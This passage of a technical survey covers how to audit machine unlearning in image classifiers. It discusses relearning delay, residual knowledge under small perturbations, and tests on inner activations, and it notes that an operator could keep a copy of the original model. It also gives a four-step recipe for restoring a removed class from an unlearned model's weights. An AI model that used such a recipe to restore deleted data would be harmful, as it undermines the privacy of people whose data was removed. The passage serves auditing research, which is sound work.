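Let the step use an image xᵢ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The two models have the same logits on xᵢ, so they also have the same g. With step size η, the logits on any other image x change by

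−η (f(x) · f(xᵢ)) g.

Only the inner product f(x) · f(xᵢ) can differ between the models. It measures how similar the two images are in the network's features. If it is 3 in the unlearned model and 1 in the reference model, the same step moves the unlearned model's logits three times as far. For the two models to stay equal after a step on any one of the images, these inner products must agree for every pair of images.

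An attacker can exploit such differences to restore a removed class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) does this without any real images. The attacker has the unlearned model's weights and knows which class the operator removed.

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the last layer classify them.
2. For each remaining class, keep the vectors it classifies most confidently, with their labels.
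3. Also keep the least confident ones, but label them as the removed class.
4. Train only the last layer on this artificial data.

The experiments used three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller ImageNet with 200 classes). After several unlearning methods, the attack recovered much of the removed class while largely preserving accuracy on the other classes. But it also had some success on reference models, and only some of the unlearning methods allowed more recovery than retraining did.

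The attack's third step may explain why. It trains the last layer to output "automobile" when the other classes fit poorly, and a reference model is also likely to have low confidence on automobiles. Dehghani and colleagues confirm that images of removed classes get much lower confidence than correctly classified images of other classes. They therefore report how far the score exceeds a reference model's, which is the relevant figure for an audit.

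*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures how slowly a network relearns when it trains on the forgotten data again. The delay is the sum, over the training steps, of the difference between the current error on those data and the lowest attainable error. If the lowest error is zero, a network with errors of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 over four measurements has a delay of 1.7, and a network with errors of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 has a delay of 3.0. Both networks start with the same error, but the first relearns faster.

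They removed 30 or 50 per cent of TinyImageNet by class. Networks unlearned by fine-tuning, random labelling or SCRUB relearned faster than those unlearned by their own method. Very small training steps made the methods harder to tell apart, though the ranking stayed largely the same.

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better, but damage to the network can also lengthen the delay. SalUn had a long delay, but in the 30 per cent experiment its accuracy on the remaining training images was 56.9 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for retraining. An auditor who wants to know whether the network resembles one that never saw the class should compare its delay with that of reference models, and count a much longer delay as a difference, as well as a shorter one.

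### Slightly changed images

Weak unlearning places no condition on deliberately altered images, even when the change is too small to see. *The Unseen Threat* argues that unlearned and retrained networks will disagree on some of these images even when the two networks are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

If we treat each image as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the two models disagree on at least half of the sphere's surface, then for large d almost every point is close to one where they disagree. This is because, in high dimensions, slightly extending a region that covers half the sphere makes it cover almost all of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions an extension of 0.1 leaves less than a millionth of the surface uncovered.

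The proposition combines this with the guarantee. It states that the models disagree at a point, or within a distance τ of it, with a probability of at least

(2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))) × (1 − r),

where r is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2).

The paper calls such disagreement inevitable, but the first factor is usually tiny. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the guaranteed probability of disagreement is at most about 0.00003. Most points on the sphere also look like noise, so we can infer little from the result about inputs near a real photograph.

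The experiment removed half the images of one CIFAR-10 class, rather than the whole class. For each forgotten image, it compared how many of 100 noisy copies the unlearned and retrained models labelled correctly. Residual knowledge is the unlearned model's count divided by the retrained model's. If the unlearned model is right on 60 copies and the retrained one on 40, the ratio is 1.5. With perturbations of size 0.03, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge. Networks that were only trained further on the remaining data had ratios close to the original model's, while gradient ascent pushed the ratio below 1 even without noise.

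The paper assumes the retrained model's ratio is exactly 1, which is true only when the model is compared with itself. Comparing two separately retrained networks would show how much of the 7 per cent is ordinary variation between training runs.

The ratio can't be applied directly to a removed class, because a reference model without an automobile output never gives the correct label, so the denominator is zero. But an auditor can add noisy images of automobiles to the test as another group, alter them in the same way for every network, and measure classifier advantage on them as usual.

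### Changes that the output layer does not show

Luo, Yin and colleagues tested how often an evaluator misses a deletion that certainly took place (*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, November 2026). They trained 502 models on photographs of pets and aircraft. To delete an image, they retrained without it, so a poor unlearning method could not explain a missed detection.

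The pet classifier has 37 breeds and 512 features. Its probabilities depend on at most 36 directions in feature space, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. The evaluator first used only the features along those 36 directions, then added other directions, up to all 512. For 7.8 per cent of the deleted images, it detected the deletion only after it included directions that the output layer doesn't use.

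Each of these deletions removed a single image. Removing a whole class changes a network far more, so the 7.8 per cent does not estimate how often class removal would escape an output test. Some of the extra detections may also be due to chance, because the evaluator tried ten different numbers of directions and had only one retrained model for each deleted image. For one photograph of a cocker spaniel, the evaluator first detected the deletion at 256 directions, but it also falsely flagged two of 50 models that had trained on the photograph. With 384 or more directions, its false alarm rate exceeded the 5 per cent limit that Luo and colleagues had set.

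### When equal outputs are the right goal

Output tests can still be the right choice. If a company runs a classifier on its own servers and outsiders see only its answers, features that never affect an answer can't reveal anything to them. Weak unlearning was designed for this situation. Requiring more than matching outputs could mean rejecting a fast method over a difference that no user or attacker could observe.

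The case depends on the weights staying private and unchanged. Publishing the model would give everyone access to its features, and further training could make hidden differences visible in its outputs. Outsiders can also submit altered images, so an audit for this setting should include some. Equal outputs protect people only against outsiders, because the company still has a network whose features it could use to recognise a removed person.

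### Training the classifier on activations

When the inner layers matter, an auditor can measure classifier advantage on them by keeping the same game but giving the distinguishing classifier the features f(x), or the activations of an earlier layer. The classifier should also receive the logits, because they also depend on the last layer, which differs between networks. The best possible advantage is then at least as high as with logits alone.

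The main difficulty is that features from separately trained networks are not directly comparable. The first logit always belongs to the same class, but the first hidden unit may respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another. Reordering the units of a layer together with their weights leaves every output unchanged, and 256 units have 256! possible orders. A classifier that receives raw features from many networks may therefore miss a large difference, so a low score would be weak evidence of unlearning. Several methods address this problem.

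- **Align the networks.** Luo and colleagues run 1,024 shared images through each network and find the rotation that brings its features closest to those of the original model, a technique called Procrustes alignment. Their networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which makes alignment easier than with independent random starts. In a class-removal audit, the common target should not be the original model behind any of the unlearned models, since those would fit it better for that reason alone.
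- **Compare similarities between images.** The inner product of two images' features does not change when someone reorders or rotates the units. Dolgova and colleagues use a related approach. They find the main patterns in how a network's features respond across a shared set of images, then group similar patterns from many networks. Because a pattern may not recur from one training run to the next, they compare sets of networks rather than pairs.
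- **Test each network separately.** Jeon and colleagues train a new classifier inside every network, so they never need to match units. The auditor can compare the resulting scores, such as accuracy on the removed class, between unlearned and reference models.

The last two approaches give only one observation per network. All three require access to the activations, and the audit still needs a baseline that compares references with each other.

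Linear filtration's score on features alone can be worked out without an experiment. All four variants keep the original model's features, so they would all get the same score as the original model, whichever replacement vector they used.

A high advantage on activations would still not prove that the network retains the class, because the network may have lost other features. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer and then trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 90.29 per cent with features from retrained models and 89.71 per cent with those from the original model. After unlearning by random labelling, it was 75.46 per cent, and the features were further from those of retrained models than the original model's features were. The researchers also prove, for a constructed example, that a model retrained without an arbitrarily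 small share of the data can learn a feature that the original model never had, so a method that only erases features could not match retraining in that example.

Activations also cannot reveal whether an operator has kept both models. If the operator supplies only the activations of h′, the auditor sees a genuine reference model. Even the stronger definition of unlearning applies only to the network that the procedure returns. An operator who retrains from scratch satisfies it exactly, even if a copy of the original model remains on another disk. To find such a copy, an auditor has to inspect the operator's storage and records.
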